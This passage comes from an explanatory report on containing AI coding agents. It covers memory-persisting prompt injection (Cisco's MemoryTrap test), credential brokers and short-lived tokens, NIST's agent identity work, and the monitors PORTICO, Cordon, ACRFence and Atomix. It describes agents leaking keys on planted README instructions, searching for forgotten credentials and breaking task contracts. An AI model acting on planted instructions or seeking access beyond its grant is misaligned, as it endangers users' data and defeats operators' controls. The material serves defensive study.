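Anthropic expects this problem to grow because agents keep more and more information between sessions, including product memory, project instruction files, folders that users share with them, and the saved state of scheduled agents. An injection in any of these loads again each time the agent starts. Anthropic compares this to ordinary computer break-ins, in which the attacker looks for a way to keep access after a restart.

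Researchers at Cisco demonstrated the problem in Claude Code. In their test, the user made a routine request for the agent to set up a repository and approved the installation of its packages. One package changed the agent's permanent settings and the memory files of every project on the computer. The text it planted reappeared in later sessions, in unrelated projects and after a restart. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the security organization OWASP, calls the flaw MemoryTrap. An interview in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* describes it as fixed. The test shows that the attack was possible, but not how often anyone has used it against real users.

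A disposable machine would have stopped some versions of this attack. Cisco's package changed files in the user's home directory. If the machine had its own home directory, those changes would have been deleted with the machine. But in Stapelberg's setup and in Claude Cowork, anything the agent saves in its shared settings folder can outlast the virtual machine. If a product keeps an agent's memory on the company's servers, replacing the user's machine doesn't affect that memory.

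Memory can also make two sessions riskier together than either is alone. Suppose the agent sees the customer file in a session without network access and saves part of it in its notes. The machine is then destroyed, and nothing has leaked. The next session has network access but no customer file, so it also looks safe, but the agent could now leak the customer data in its notes. Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless was meant to prevent this.

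Starting each session with no memory would solve both problems, but the agent would have to relearn how the project works, and the developer would have to repeat the previous day's corrections. A less drastic precaution is to keep the agent's notes in the repository. Changes to the notes then appear in a pull request, where a reviewer may notice that a tax fix has also altered the agent's instructions, and Git can restore the earlier version. The reviewer still has to recognize a harmful line, which may look like ordinary advice about error reports. Anthropic expects that products will increasingly need good classifiers to check saved text when a session starts. Classifiers can also miss a planted instruction, which then remains in the saved text for the next session.

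## Can access itself be made short-lived?

Deleting a machine doesn't cancel a key copied from it, so one remedy is to make access temporary as well. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that some people who run short-lived agents don't realize that the agents' credentials should also be short-lived.

An operator can give a token an expiry time, limit it to one resource, or keep the key outside the environment. In the last case, a program called a *credential broker* holds the key and attaches it to the agent's approved requests.

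### Tokens that expire

Agents often carry *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who presents them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems*, many traditional security controls no longer help once a service accepts a valid token. An attacker who has a token may get in even where login requires a second factor.

An expiry time limits how long a stolen token is useful. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes an August 2025 attack through Salesloft Drift, a marketing product with an AI chat agent. The attackers used months-old tokens to get into more than 700 organizations. The tj-actions attackers also waited months before using a stolen token. If these tokens had lasted only an hour, they would have expired before the attackers used them.

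But a short-lived token can do as much harm as a permanent one until it expires. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment has 30 minutes on average to use it, and deleting a database can take a single request. A one-hour limit on PocketOS's account-wide token might have saved the company's database, but only because the token would probably have expired before the agent found it.

An agent that works all day on one-hour tokens needs a way to get new ones, and whatever it uses to get them is more valuable to a thief than any single token. The platform running the agent can confirm its identity, so the agent doesn't need to store a long-lived secret. SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs, supports this, and NIST considers it a good starting point for agents.

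NIST also recommends tokens that require proof of possession. With one such protocol, DPoP, the program signs each request with a private key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. A token copied into a public log is useless by itself. Destroying the agent's machine also makes the token useless, unless the private key is stored elsewhere or an attacker has copied it. An attacker who controls the machine while it is running can still send signed requests from it.

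### Tokens narrowed to one resource

A token can be limited both in where it works and in what it permits there. An *audience-restricted* token specifies the service it is for, and other services reject it. That restriction alone doesn't limit what the agent can do at that service. Railway's project tokens have a similar gap.

Traditional tokens describe permissions in broad categories, such as "write to repositories". Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth (a standard way to let one service act for a user on another), allows much more specific permissions. In the tax example, the agent could request permission to refund up to $12 on one order instead of general access to payments. When agents hand work to other agents, another specification, Transaction Tokens, carries the details of the original permission along the chain, which helps ensure that each agent passes on less access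 than it has.

Narrow tokens limit the damage from theft and from the agent's own mistakes, but an agent whose token works only on the test database can still wreck that database.

A narrow token also doesn't help if the agent can find a broader one. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may look for forgotten credentials or exploit a flaw to gain more access. So the developer has to remove old keys from the machine as well as issue a new one.

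### One request through a broker

The usual way to give an agent a key is still to put it in an environment variable, a named value that any program in the sandbox can read. Fly.io's *Everyone says computers now* complains that with this arrangement "the security boundary is vibes". A broker avoids it. Suppose the agent fixing the tax bug works in a Deno sandbox and needs current tax rates from an online service that requires a key:

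1. The developer gives the key to Deno and approves the tax service's address. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally hold the key contains only a placeholder.
2. The agent writes a script that requests the rate for an order, using the placeholder as if it were the key.
3. When the request leaves the sandbox for the approved address, Deno replaces the placeholder with the real key.
4. The tax service accepts the key and returns the rate to the agent.

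If an attacker plants instructions in a README to print the key or send it to a stranger, the agent can leak only the placeholder. The agent doesn't have the key, so this protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack.

Vercel's proxy adds the credential to the headers, the lines of information that accompany a web request. If a program in the sandbox has already filled in those headers, the proxy overwrites them. This should also defeat an attack like the one on Cowork, in which a malicious file supplied the attacker's key for Anthropic's servers. The proxy would replace that key with the user's, so any uploaded files would go to the user's account.

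The broker becomes a target because it holds real keys and can reach places that the sandbox can't. Fly.io's broker checks every request to an address chosen by the customer and blocks any aimed at itself or at private networks. Otherwise, an agent might use the broker to reach Fly.io's internal systems.

A broker keeps the key secret but still carries out harmful requests that its rules allow. If the rules check only the address, the broker attaches the key to requests to delete a database as well as requests to read it. An attacker who controls the agent can't steal the key but can use it through the broker for as long as the sandbox runs. If the broker accepts requests only from that sandbox, destroying the sandbox ends the attacker's access.

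The agent can also leak data it obtains through the broker. Sprites have unrestricted network access by default, so an agent could read private messages and post them elsewhere. Preventing this requires restricting outbound traffic as well.

Some platforms still don't broker credentials. Fly.io compared eight and found that three do (its own Sprites, Runloop and Vercel) and two don't (E2B and Modal), but it found no documentation either way for the other three. Fly.io is promoting its own product, and its comparison doesn't include Deno.

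### Inserting a key or issuing an identity

A broker can insert an existing key or obtain a new credential, with its own limits, specifically for the agent's connection. *Everyone says computers now* illustrates the difference with Discourse, a program for running online forums. If a broker inserts an administrator's key, the key stays out of the sandbox, but the agent can still do anything an administrator can. Fly.io's broker instead asks the user to approve the connection on the forum and receives a credential with only that user's permissions. An agent using an ordinary member's credential can't delete the whole forum, even if it misunderstands its task.

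This helps less when the user has broad permissions. If the forum's administrator approves the connection, a credential that inherits their permissions may allow almost as much as the administrator's own key. Similarly, if a developer can delete the live database, an agent with the developer's permissions could delete it too. An agent's permissions should therefore be narrower than its user's and limited to what the task requires.

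Partly for accountability, NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. If an agent logs in as the developer, the records can't show which of them deleted a file, and it is harder to cancel the agent's access without locking out the developer.

NIST also notes that an agent can get around all of this by asking the user for a password. Some agents can request extra information during a task through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Asking for sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's guidance, but a user who types in a password gives the agent a credential that no broker controls.

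The table applies the measures to an agent that works with a cloud database.

| Measure | If a thief copies what the agent holds | If the agent sends a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token with full access | The thief has full access for up to an hour | The service carries out the request |
| Token for the test database only | The thief can reach only the test database | Only the test database is at risk |
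| Broker that inserts the owner's key | The thief gets no key | The request succeeds if the broker's rules allow it |
| Broker with a limited identity | The thief gets no key | The request succeeds only if the identity also permits it |

Teams can combine these measures, for example by having a broker hold a one-hour token for the test database.

### PORTICO: access for one part of a task

An hour is an arbitrary limit, because the agent may need a file for five minutes and keep access for the other 55. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title to mean access that remains after the reason for granting it has ended. The paper's system, PORTICO, is a monitor between the model and its tools. It ends access when a part of the task is finished.

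PORTICO starts from a *task contract*, a file that lists what the agent can use from the beginning, what it may request later, when that extra access ends, and what is always forbidden. In the main example, an agent has to give a Python program an optional timeout, a limit on how long an operation may take. This requires changing `src/api.py` and then `src/serialization.py`, which converts data for storage or transmission. The agent can edit the first file and its tests immediately, but must request access to edit the second. It is never allowed to read some packaging notes, change the list of required packages or contact any network address.

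The task then goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes. PORTICO refuses because no rule in the contract allows it.
2. The agent requests access to `src/serialization.py`. This matches a rule, so PORTICO issues *handles*, references that each work for one resource and one kind of action, and only during this grant. The request doesn't open the file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
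4. The relevant tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the options it shows the model.
5. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO rejects it before anything happens to the file.

The rule for permitting an action *α* can be written as:

permit(*α*) = global_ok(*α*) ∧ phase_ok(*α*) ∧ (initial(*α*) ∨ live(*α*))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The action must break none of the general prohibitions and must fit the current phase of work, such as inspecting or testing. It must also be part of the agent's initial access or be covered by a live grant. Editing `src/serialization.py` was not part of the initial access, so the agent can do it only while the grant is live.

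The agent can't decide when a grant closes. PORTICO accepts a result from tests it launched itself, a signal from the workflow software, or a decision by an authenticated person as evidence that a subgoal is complete, but it ignores the model's own statement. The agent needs a new event from one of these trusted sources to reopen a closed grant, so a planted instruction can't restore access by persuading the model that the job isn't finished.

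### What the PORTICO tests show

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same points but never revoked them. Both versions completed all 10 runs of one test. When the agent later tried to reread a file, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts and the other version permitted all 10.

In a separate check, scripts used a grant to write to a file, then tried again after the grant had closed. PORTICO allowed none of the six forbidden writes, while the version without revocation allowed all six. The results were the same in six tests where a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a malicious instruction to reuse its old access to files, Git or the network.

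These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never revokes access lets agents reuse it. They confirm that PORTICO's revocation works as intended, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old access in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted writes as a check that the system follows its own protocol.

Other tests compared PORTICO with more common restrictions. In 17 scenarios that put tempting but forbidden resources within reach, the agent broke the contract in 86% of runs with a coarse sandbox, 82% with a static allowlist and none with PORTICO. PORTICO's rules came from the same contract used for scoring, so a perfect score is expected if the monitor works. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, no system recorded a violation, even when the agent had full access. The benefit therefore depends on whether something tempts the agent to leave its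 task.

PORTICO also stopped some legitimate work. On a set of coding tasks that often needed extra files, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with the static allowlist. It completed only about 21% when it couldn't request extra access, so the grants recovered most of the lost work. In separate tests on real projects, the agent completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 with the version without revocation. Some contracts closed access too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and some models didn't ask for a new grant.

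Hiding closed handles from the model may matter less than rejecting them. In four test episodes, agents that still saw a broad range of options made 84 forbidden attempts, compared with 67 under PORTICO. In a smaller check, they made fewer attempts than agents under PORTICO, 39 compared with 48. Both systems blocked every attempt, so what the agents saw made no difference to the damage.

PORTICO's guarantees depend on a correct contract and on every tool call passing through the monitor. If the contract lets the agent request the wrong file, PORTICO will grant access to it. If a program can reach the disk or network by another route, closing a handle won't stop it. When PORTICO can't classify a shell command, it refuses the command or asks for explicit approval. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether different authors would write the same one. However,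 eight templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures on tasks held back for testing, so teams may not have to write each contract from scratch.

Revocation also doesn't remove what the model has already read. In the tax example, PORTICO could let the agent open the customer file while it reproduces the bug and then revoke its access. A malicious README that the agent read afterward couldn't make it open the file again, but the customers' names might still be in its conversation. To prevent a leak, the developer would also have to restrict where the agent can send data, or start a new session without the old conversation.

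### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how companies should identify agents and control their access. The draft came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. It asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. PORTICO leaves much the same problem to whoever writes its contract.

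The draft proposed adapting existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, rather than inventing a separate system for agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a listing for a November conference talk.

In September, NIST (2026) finalized its general guidelines on protecting tokens. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). They are written for cloud services in general, so they don't settle how much access a particular agent should have. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of posts on agents in October.

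The agent project is at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI) summarizes the comments and invites more. The center plans a demonstration and eventually a practice guide with detailed examples. The initial work will cover agents that companies run on their own systems and leave the harder problem of agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

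## Can effects outside the environment be delayed or undone?

Ending an agent's access stops further requests, but it doesn't undo the effects of requests that a service has already carried out. The operator can try to reverse those effects afterward, or hold requests back until someone has checked them.

Suppose the tax bug seems to have left some orders with too little tax, and the shop asks the agent to correct them. The agent changes the tax recorded on one order from $8 to $12, charges the customer's card the $4 difference, and emails a new invoice. Then the shop discovers that $8 was right. It can restore the old figure in the order and refund the $4, although the customer's statement will show both transactions and the payment company may keep a fee. It can't take back the email, and if the agent sent the invoice to the wrong address, a stranger now has the customer's details.

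Putting the old figure back is *exact restoration*. The refund is *compensation*, a later action that offsets the first without erasing it. Sending the invoice to a stranger is irreversible, because no later action can make them forget what it contains.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
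2. Whoever wants to undo the action already has permission to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The order record meets all three conditions if the shop saved the old figure and no customer has seen the new one. A log that shows what changed may meet only the first. Local checkpoints usually meet all three for files in a sandbox, because the operator controls the sandbox and outsiders can't see into it.

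Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements in a scale with five classes. The examples here come from the tax bug.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside | Reading an order | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Changing a tax figure after saving the old one | Act, then notify someone |
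| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Charging a card | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to the shop's systems | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing an invoice to a stranger | Never act without a person's authorization |

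The classes don't measure how serious an action is. A mistaken $50,000 charge is compensable, but it could leave the customer unable to pay rent until the refund arrives.

An action's class can depend on the tool's arguments, since the same database tool may be able to read an order or delete it. An unclassified tool counts as irreversible unless it has trusted information about its effects. An operator can lower some actions to R1 by saving a copy first, but if the copy fails, the original class applies again. Backups cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

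### Most tools that change something can't be undone

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and judged that 333 of them change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 (57%) irreversible. These figures count tools, not uses, so they don't show how often agents do something irreversible. For example, a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times for every message it sends.

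The ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of these ratings (51%) matched the draft. Sufi chose a less reversible class for 67 tools and a more reversible one for six.

This is weak evidence about how accurate the drafts are. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample also included every tool in classes R1 and R2, where he disagreed with the draft most. If each class were weighted by its share of the 536 tools, the match would be about 74%.

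For R1, Sufi accepted 30 of the 34 "irreversible" labels in the sample but only one of the 31 "restorable" labels. Some of the disagreements were about whether to count outsiders who might see a change, and about who could carry out the recovery. On the stricter reading, hardly any of these tools allow exact restoration.

### Restoring a snapshot can erase a colleague's work

Even when exact restoration is possible, it may do new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file, a person edited a different paragraph, and the system restored the copy it had saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake, but it also erased the person's edit in all four versions of the test.

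Two safer methods were tested. The first restores the old copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. When someone had, it protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. The second, a *three-way merge*, compares the file before the agent's edit, after it, and now. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When both edits were on the same line, it changed nothing and left the conflict unresolved.

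A database test had a similar result. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the system undid the agent's action by deleting the table, including the new row. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have passed. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's earlier one in place.

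The tests used small, artificial files, and the changes came one after another, so the results don't show how often this happens. But the risk grows with the number of people who write to the same place. Inside a sandbox, the agent is usually the only one writing. If the shop restored its whole live database to an hour ago, it would lose every order placed since then.

### Compensation

Compensation avoids this problem by reversing particular actions and leaving everything else alone. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the approach for databases in 1987 and called a sequence of reversible steps a *saga*.

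*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that records what it would need to reverse each supported tool call an agent makes. To roll back, the system reverses the calls from last to first, then restores the sandbox from a snapshot. It works backwards because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the agent created a customer account and then an order under it, the system has to delete the order before the account.

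Planarian is meant to restore a state that is "logically equivalent" to the earlier one but may not be identical. When Waghmare and Sufi created a database table with automatic numbering and then deleted it, the database still contained an empty internal table for keeping track of the numbers. Few people would care about that difference, but a customer who was charged and then refunded might care more, especially if the charge caused another payment to fail.

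A reversing action must also exist and work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can fail, as it could in the shop's case if the customer has closed the card. The user may then believe the system has undone more than it has. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes an interface for agents that operate ordinary apps, therefore has the rollback screen mark the effects that it can't compensate automatically.

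### Cordon holds a task's effects until the end

Compensation cannot make a leaked secret private again, so the alternative is to check the message before sending it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as one transaction and releases nothing until it has checked all of it.

Their example is an agent that investigates an outage. It has to read the application's logs, find the fault and tell the engineers on call through a Slack channel. The logs happen to contain an API key, which would give anyone in the channel access to another service. The task goes as follows:

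1. The agent reads the logs. Cordon gives the result an identifier and records that it contains a secret.
2. The agent summarizes the logs. Cordon records that the summary came from them.
3. The agent writes a note on how to repair the fault. Cordon makes this change on a copy of the workspace, called the *shadow state*. The agent can read its note there, but the real folder stays the same.
4. The agent posts the summary to Slack. Cordon puts the message in a queue, called the *effect outbox*, along with its destination, its origins and any approval it has.
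5. Cordon checks the whole task. It finds a path from the logs to the summary to the Slack message, so it checks whether the channel may receive information derived from that secret.
6. If the task passes, Cordon commits it by moving the note into the real folder and sending the message. If the task fails, Cordon aborts it, which discards the note and cancels the message. It can also hold the message until a person decides.

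Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction *T* as:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *Cₜ*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*Cₜ* is the set of rules at that moment, which combine what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the system's policy. *E* is the set of outgoing actions, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies the rules, every outgoing action is still queued, and Cordon can still undo every local change.

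No single step in the example looks wrong, because the agent has to read the logs and the engineers expect a message. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key would catch an exact copy but could miss one that the agent had encoded or split up. Cordon tracks where the message came from, so it doesn't need to find the key in it.

The same caution can block harmless messages. A summary that says only "the disk is full" also comes from the logs, so the rule as written would require Cordon to block it unless the channel was authorized. Someone still has to decide what information each channel may receive.

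Running a command on a copy also shows what it changes. In one test, a routine-looking helper command added a line to the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The request to run the command didn't mention this. Cordon ran it on the copy, detected which file had changed and stopped the change from reaching the real file. This is an advantage over Yan's system, which keeps a command's changes whenever the command reports success.

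### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. They built adapters that imitate existing kinds of defense, such as approval rules, sandboxes and output filters. These stopped 14 of the 45 before commit, detected five only afterward and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

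The test's design favored Cordon. Chen and colleagues created the 45 workflows by combining nine categories of existing defense with five kinds of risk, and they chose risks that can be detected only by examining several steps together. The workflows are therefore variations on five problems that Cordon was designed to solve. The adapters may also be weaker than the products they imitate, and nobody in the test was trying to get around Cordon.

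Every workflow was risky, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45. Two separate tests provide some reassurance that Cordon doesn't block ordinary tasks. The agent completed 90% of one set with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it completed all of the other set either way. But these general benchmarks don't measure how Cordon handles harmless tasks that involve secrets.

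Stopping a task often means asking someone to approve it. In runs where the simulated user approved everything, the 45 workflows produced 45 approval requests, and the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. Users can read one request per task more carefully than one per command, and they can see the whole plan when they decide, though a tired user can still approve a bad request.

Cordon can hold back only the effects it can detect. If a plugin can't describe what it changes, Cordon rejects the call or records that something has crossed the boundary. After Cordon sends a message, it can keep a record for an audit or for compensation, but it can't recall the message.

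### Why a restored agent can repeat an action

Rolling an agent back can create new outside effects. In an example from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent transfers $500 and crashes before saving its progress. The software restores the last checkpoint, from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the transfer, so it sends another $500.

Banks and other services have a standard protection against repeated requests, called an *idempotency key*. The sender attaches this unique label to a request, and if the same label arrives twice, the service acts only once. This works for ordinary programs because they resend the same request, but a language model rewrites the request from scratch and may give it a new label. The bank then treats the second transfer as a new one, and Bob receives $1,000. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't reliably prevent this,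 because tiny rounding differences on the processor can still change what it writes.

Zheng and colleagues tested this in Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B with a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all 10 runs where they restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 where they didn't. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 70% with restoring and as high as about 30% without it, but that is still a large difference. Someone who stands to gain from a second payment could also cause the crash on purpose.

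Restoring an earlier state can also bring back permissions the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent uses it. After a rollback, the agent has the approval again and no memory of using it. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times this was tried, but one that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

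Changing when the agent saves a checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with an outside action, such as a payment or a message, and made each one fail between the action and the checkpoint. When the agent acted first and saved afterward, recovery went wrong in 90 of them, usually by repeating the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, usually by skipping an action that had never happened. These rates don't reflect ordinary use, because the tests forced each failure at the worst possible moment. In 1,735 runs on standard benchmarks, they found outside effects missing from the restored agent's records in only 2.3%, mainly because few of the tasks used outside services.

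A lost reply can cause duplicates even when nothing is rolled back. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) let a service carry out a request but dropped its reply, so the agent saw an error. Retrying produced a duplicate in 53% of trials. They then had the surrounding software calculate the idempotency key from the task and the call's arguments, so the model couldn't invent a new one. This eliminated duplicates in the three workflows (out of 12) whose services supported such keys, but the other services ignored them, so the rate across all 12 fell only to 45%. The main study used two small open models, but a more capable model can't make a service recognize a key it doesn't support.

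### ACRFence's record of irreversible effects

Zheng and colleagues propose to keep a log of every irreversible action outside the checkpoint, so that a rollback doesn't erase it. After a restore, a second AI model compares each new request with the log and chooses among three responses:

- If the request means the same as an earlier one and differs only in details such as the reference number, ACRFence returns the old reply and sends nothing.
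- If the request differs in substance, for example because it names another recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows what happened before. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task.
- If the request would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent before it tries.

In Bob's case, the agent would receive the original confirmation and carry on as if it had just made the transfer.

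Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem but did not build ACRFence, so its error rate is unknown. The comparing model could miss a repeated payment or mistake a new one for a repeat. If the shop owes Bob two payments of $500, for example, the second may look like a repeat. Where a service allows it, checking whether the first payment went through is simpler.

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and coding tools and found reports of repeated or leftover effects for all of them. None of the 12 guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

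### When a task can't wait

The Slack message in Cordon's example can wait because the agent doesn't need a reply, but many tasks depend on one. An agent can't give a customer a refund number until the payment company issues it, and it can't find out whether a restart fixes a live server without restarting the server. If the system queues these requests, the agent must stop or guess the result.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this by delaying only the actions that nobody can undo. In its example, an agent booking a trip reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately and gets real confirmations, because it can cancel the reservations later, sometimes for a fee. Atomix holds the confirmation email and shows the agent only that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

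Atomix released none of the 500 test emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or the task had timed out. It delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks. Relying on compensation let out 400 of the 500 bad emails, and restoring a checkpoint and retrying let out 200. Two older transaction methods also released no bad emails, but they needed more custom code for each tool.

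These results depend on the tools being labeled correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of the 500 bad emails were sent. Sufi disagreed with half of the draft ratings he checked, which suggests that such mistakes will be common.

Atomix can't help when an action is irreversible and the next step depends on the response. This is true of every email an agent sends while negotiating a price with a supplier. The operator has to check each message separately and loses the advantage of judging the task as a whole. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a "defer" option for such cases. It holds an action until a stated condition is true. If a deadline passes first, it can pause the task or hand the decision to a person.

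Another way to keep the agent working is to simulate the answer. *Gecko* (2026) lets an agent read from a real database but simulates the tools that change it. In its test on a retail service, six of the 13 tools only read data. An agent could plan a batch of refunds this way, using real orders, before it moved any money. But a simulated payment company may accept a card that the real one would decline, so the plan could fail when the agent carries it out.

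Letting an agent read freely isn't always safe either, because a request for a web page can carry stolen data in its address. Waghmare and Sufi examined recordings of 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule requiring approval before every change would have paused 18 of them. A stricter rule, which also required approval for web requests once the agent had read any data, would have paused all 29, and would have added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the first rule produced in 1,209 ordinary runs. The agent needs the page to continue, so a system can't hold a web request until the end of the task, and egress control is still necessary.

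The information an agent relied on can also change during a long delay. For example, a colleague may refund the same order while the agent's refund waits in a queue. Atomix therefore records the version of everything the agent has read. If another task running through Atomix changes any of it before the commit, Atomix abandons the transaction and tries again with current data. It can't detect changes that people make outside Atomix.

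Even the commit can partly fail. If a task ends with two emails, Atomix has to send them one after the other. If the second fails permanently, Atomix can report the problem but can't recall the first. Guaranteeing that either both are sent or neither is would require the outside services to cooperate, and ordinary email servers don't support this.

A service can also build in the delay itself, as Railway now does for deletions. The agent gets an immediate response and can keep working, but its operator can't add such a delay to a service that doesn't offer one.

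## What does each approach cost?

Renting a disposable machine for ten minutes costs a few cents, far less than ten minutes of a developer's time. The cost of either approach therefore depends mainly on how often a person has to wait, approve a command or fix a rule.

### Renting the machine

Sandbox providers charge for processor time and memory. The table compares four providers' rates for a machine with 4 GB of memory and two *virtual processors*, which are shares of a physical chip allotted to a virtual machine. The rates come from E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*, the price lists of Modal and AWS, and, for Fly.io, Willison's (2026) calculation in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*.

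| Provider | Date of rates | Per processor-hour | Per GB-hour of memory | Ten-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | August 2026 | $0.050 | $0.016 | 2.8¢ |
| Modal | Undated | $0.071 | $0.024 | 4.0¢ |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | September 2026 | $0.100 | $0.013 | 4.2¢ |
| Fly.io Sprites | January 2026 | $0.070 | $0.044 | 5.3¢ |

The last column assumes that an agent uses the whole machine the whole time, which agents rarely do. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that running tools took 39% of an agent's time on average across three sets of coding problems. Most of the rest was spent waiting for the model to reply. E2B charges for the processors and memory a customer has reserved, so its customers pay for the waiting too. Fly.io charges for what the programs actually use. Willison cites Fly.io's estimate of 46 cents for an intensive four-hour coding session,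 or about two cents for ten minutes, which is well below Fly.io's figure in the table.

Memory is awkward to reserve because agents need a lot of it for very short periods. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code working on 144 programming tasks. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 MB but briefly reached 4,060 MB. An operator who reserves enough for the peak wastes over 90% of it, but reserving less risks the system killing the agent halfway through. AWS lets a machine grow to four times its normal size and charges for the extra only while programs are using it.

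Subscription fees can matter more than any of these rates. E2B's *Billing & limits* lists a $150 monthly plan, which a team needs to run more than 20 sandboxes at once or keep one running for over an hour. At 2,200 tasks a month, the fee adds about seven cents per task, more than twice the cost of the computing.

### Starting up and starting over

Slow start-up was once a serious objection to giving every job its own virtual machine. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual view at the time that virtual machines were more secure than containers but had more overhead. The Firecracker software greatly reduced that overhead. According to a summary of the paper, also called *Firecracker* (2020), a microVM booted in about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request to start it. Each one needed about 3 MB of extra memory, compared with 131 MB under QEMU, an older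 program for running virtual machines.

An agent needs more than a booted kernel, though. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, preparing the container and starting the agent took 31–48% of total task time. For a median run of 8.1 minutes, that is at least two and a half minutes, excluding the time to download images, which averaged 3.5 GB. Most of the delay came from how Podman, their container software, reassigns file ownership in large images, so other systems may avoid it. AWS builds an image once, starts the developer's application in it and saves a snapshot that includes the running programs. Each new machine starts from that snapshot. Loading a 2 GB snapshot costs about a third of a cent.

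Installing packages took only about 10% of the time that agents spent on shell commands, or 1–2% of the time spent on the whole task. But each project came with its own prepared image, so an agent starting from a bare copy of Linux would have much more to install.

If the operator stops an agent and its conversation is lost, a new agent has to reread the project and reconstruct the lost context. It may also produce a different solution. When Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions. Restarting the agent on the tax bug might produce a different fix, which the developer would have to review from the beginning.

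Copying a code change out of a sandbox costs almost nothing, and large files cost only a little more. In March 2026 Vercel charged $0.15 per gigabyte of data transfer on its paid plans, so moving a 20 GB database out would have cost $3. Failing to copy results out in time is a bigger problem. E2B destroys a sandbox after five minutes unless the developer sets a longer limit or chooses to pause it instead, and nobody can recover the contents of a destroyed sandbox.

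### Rules, attention and blocked work

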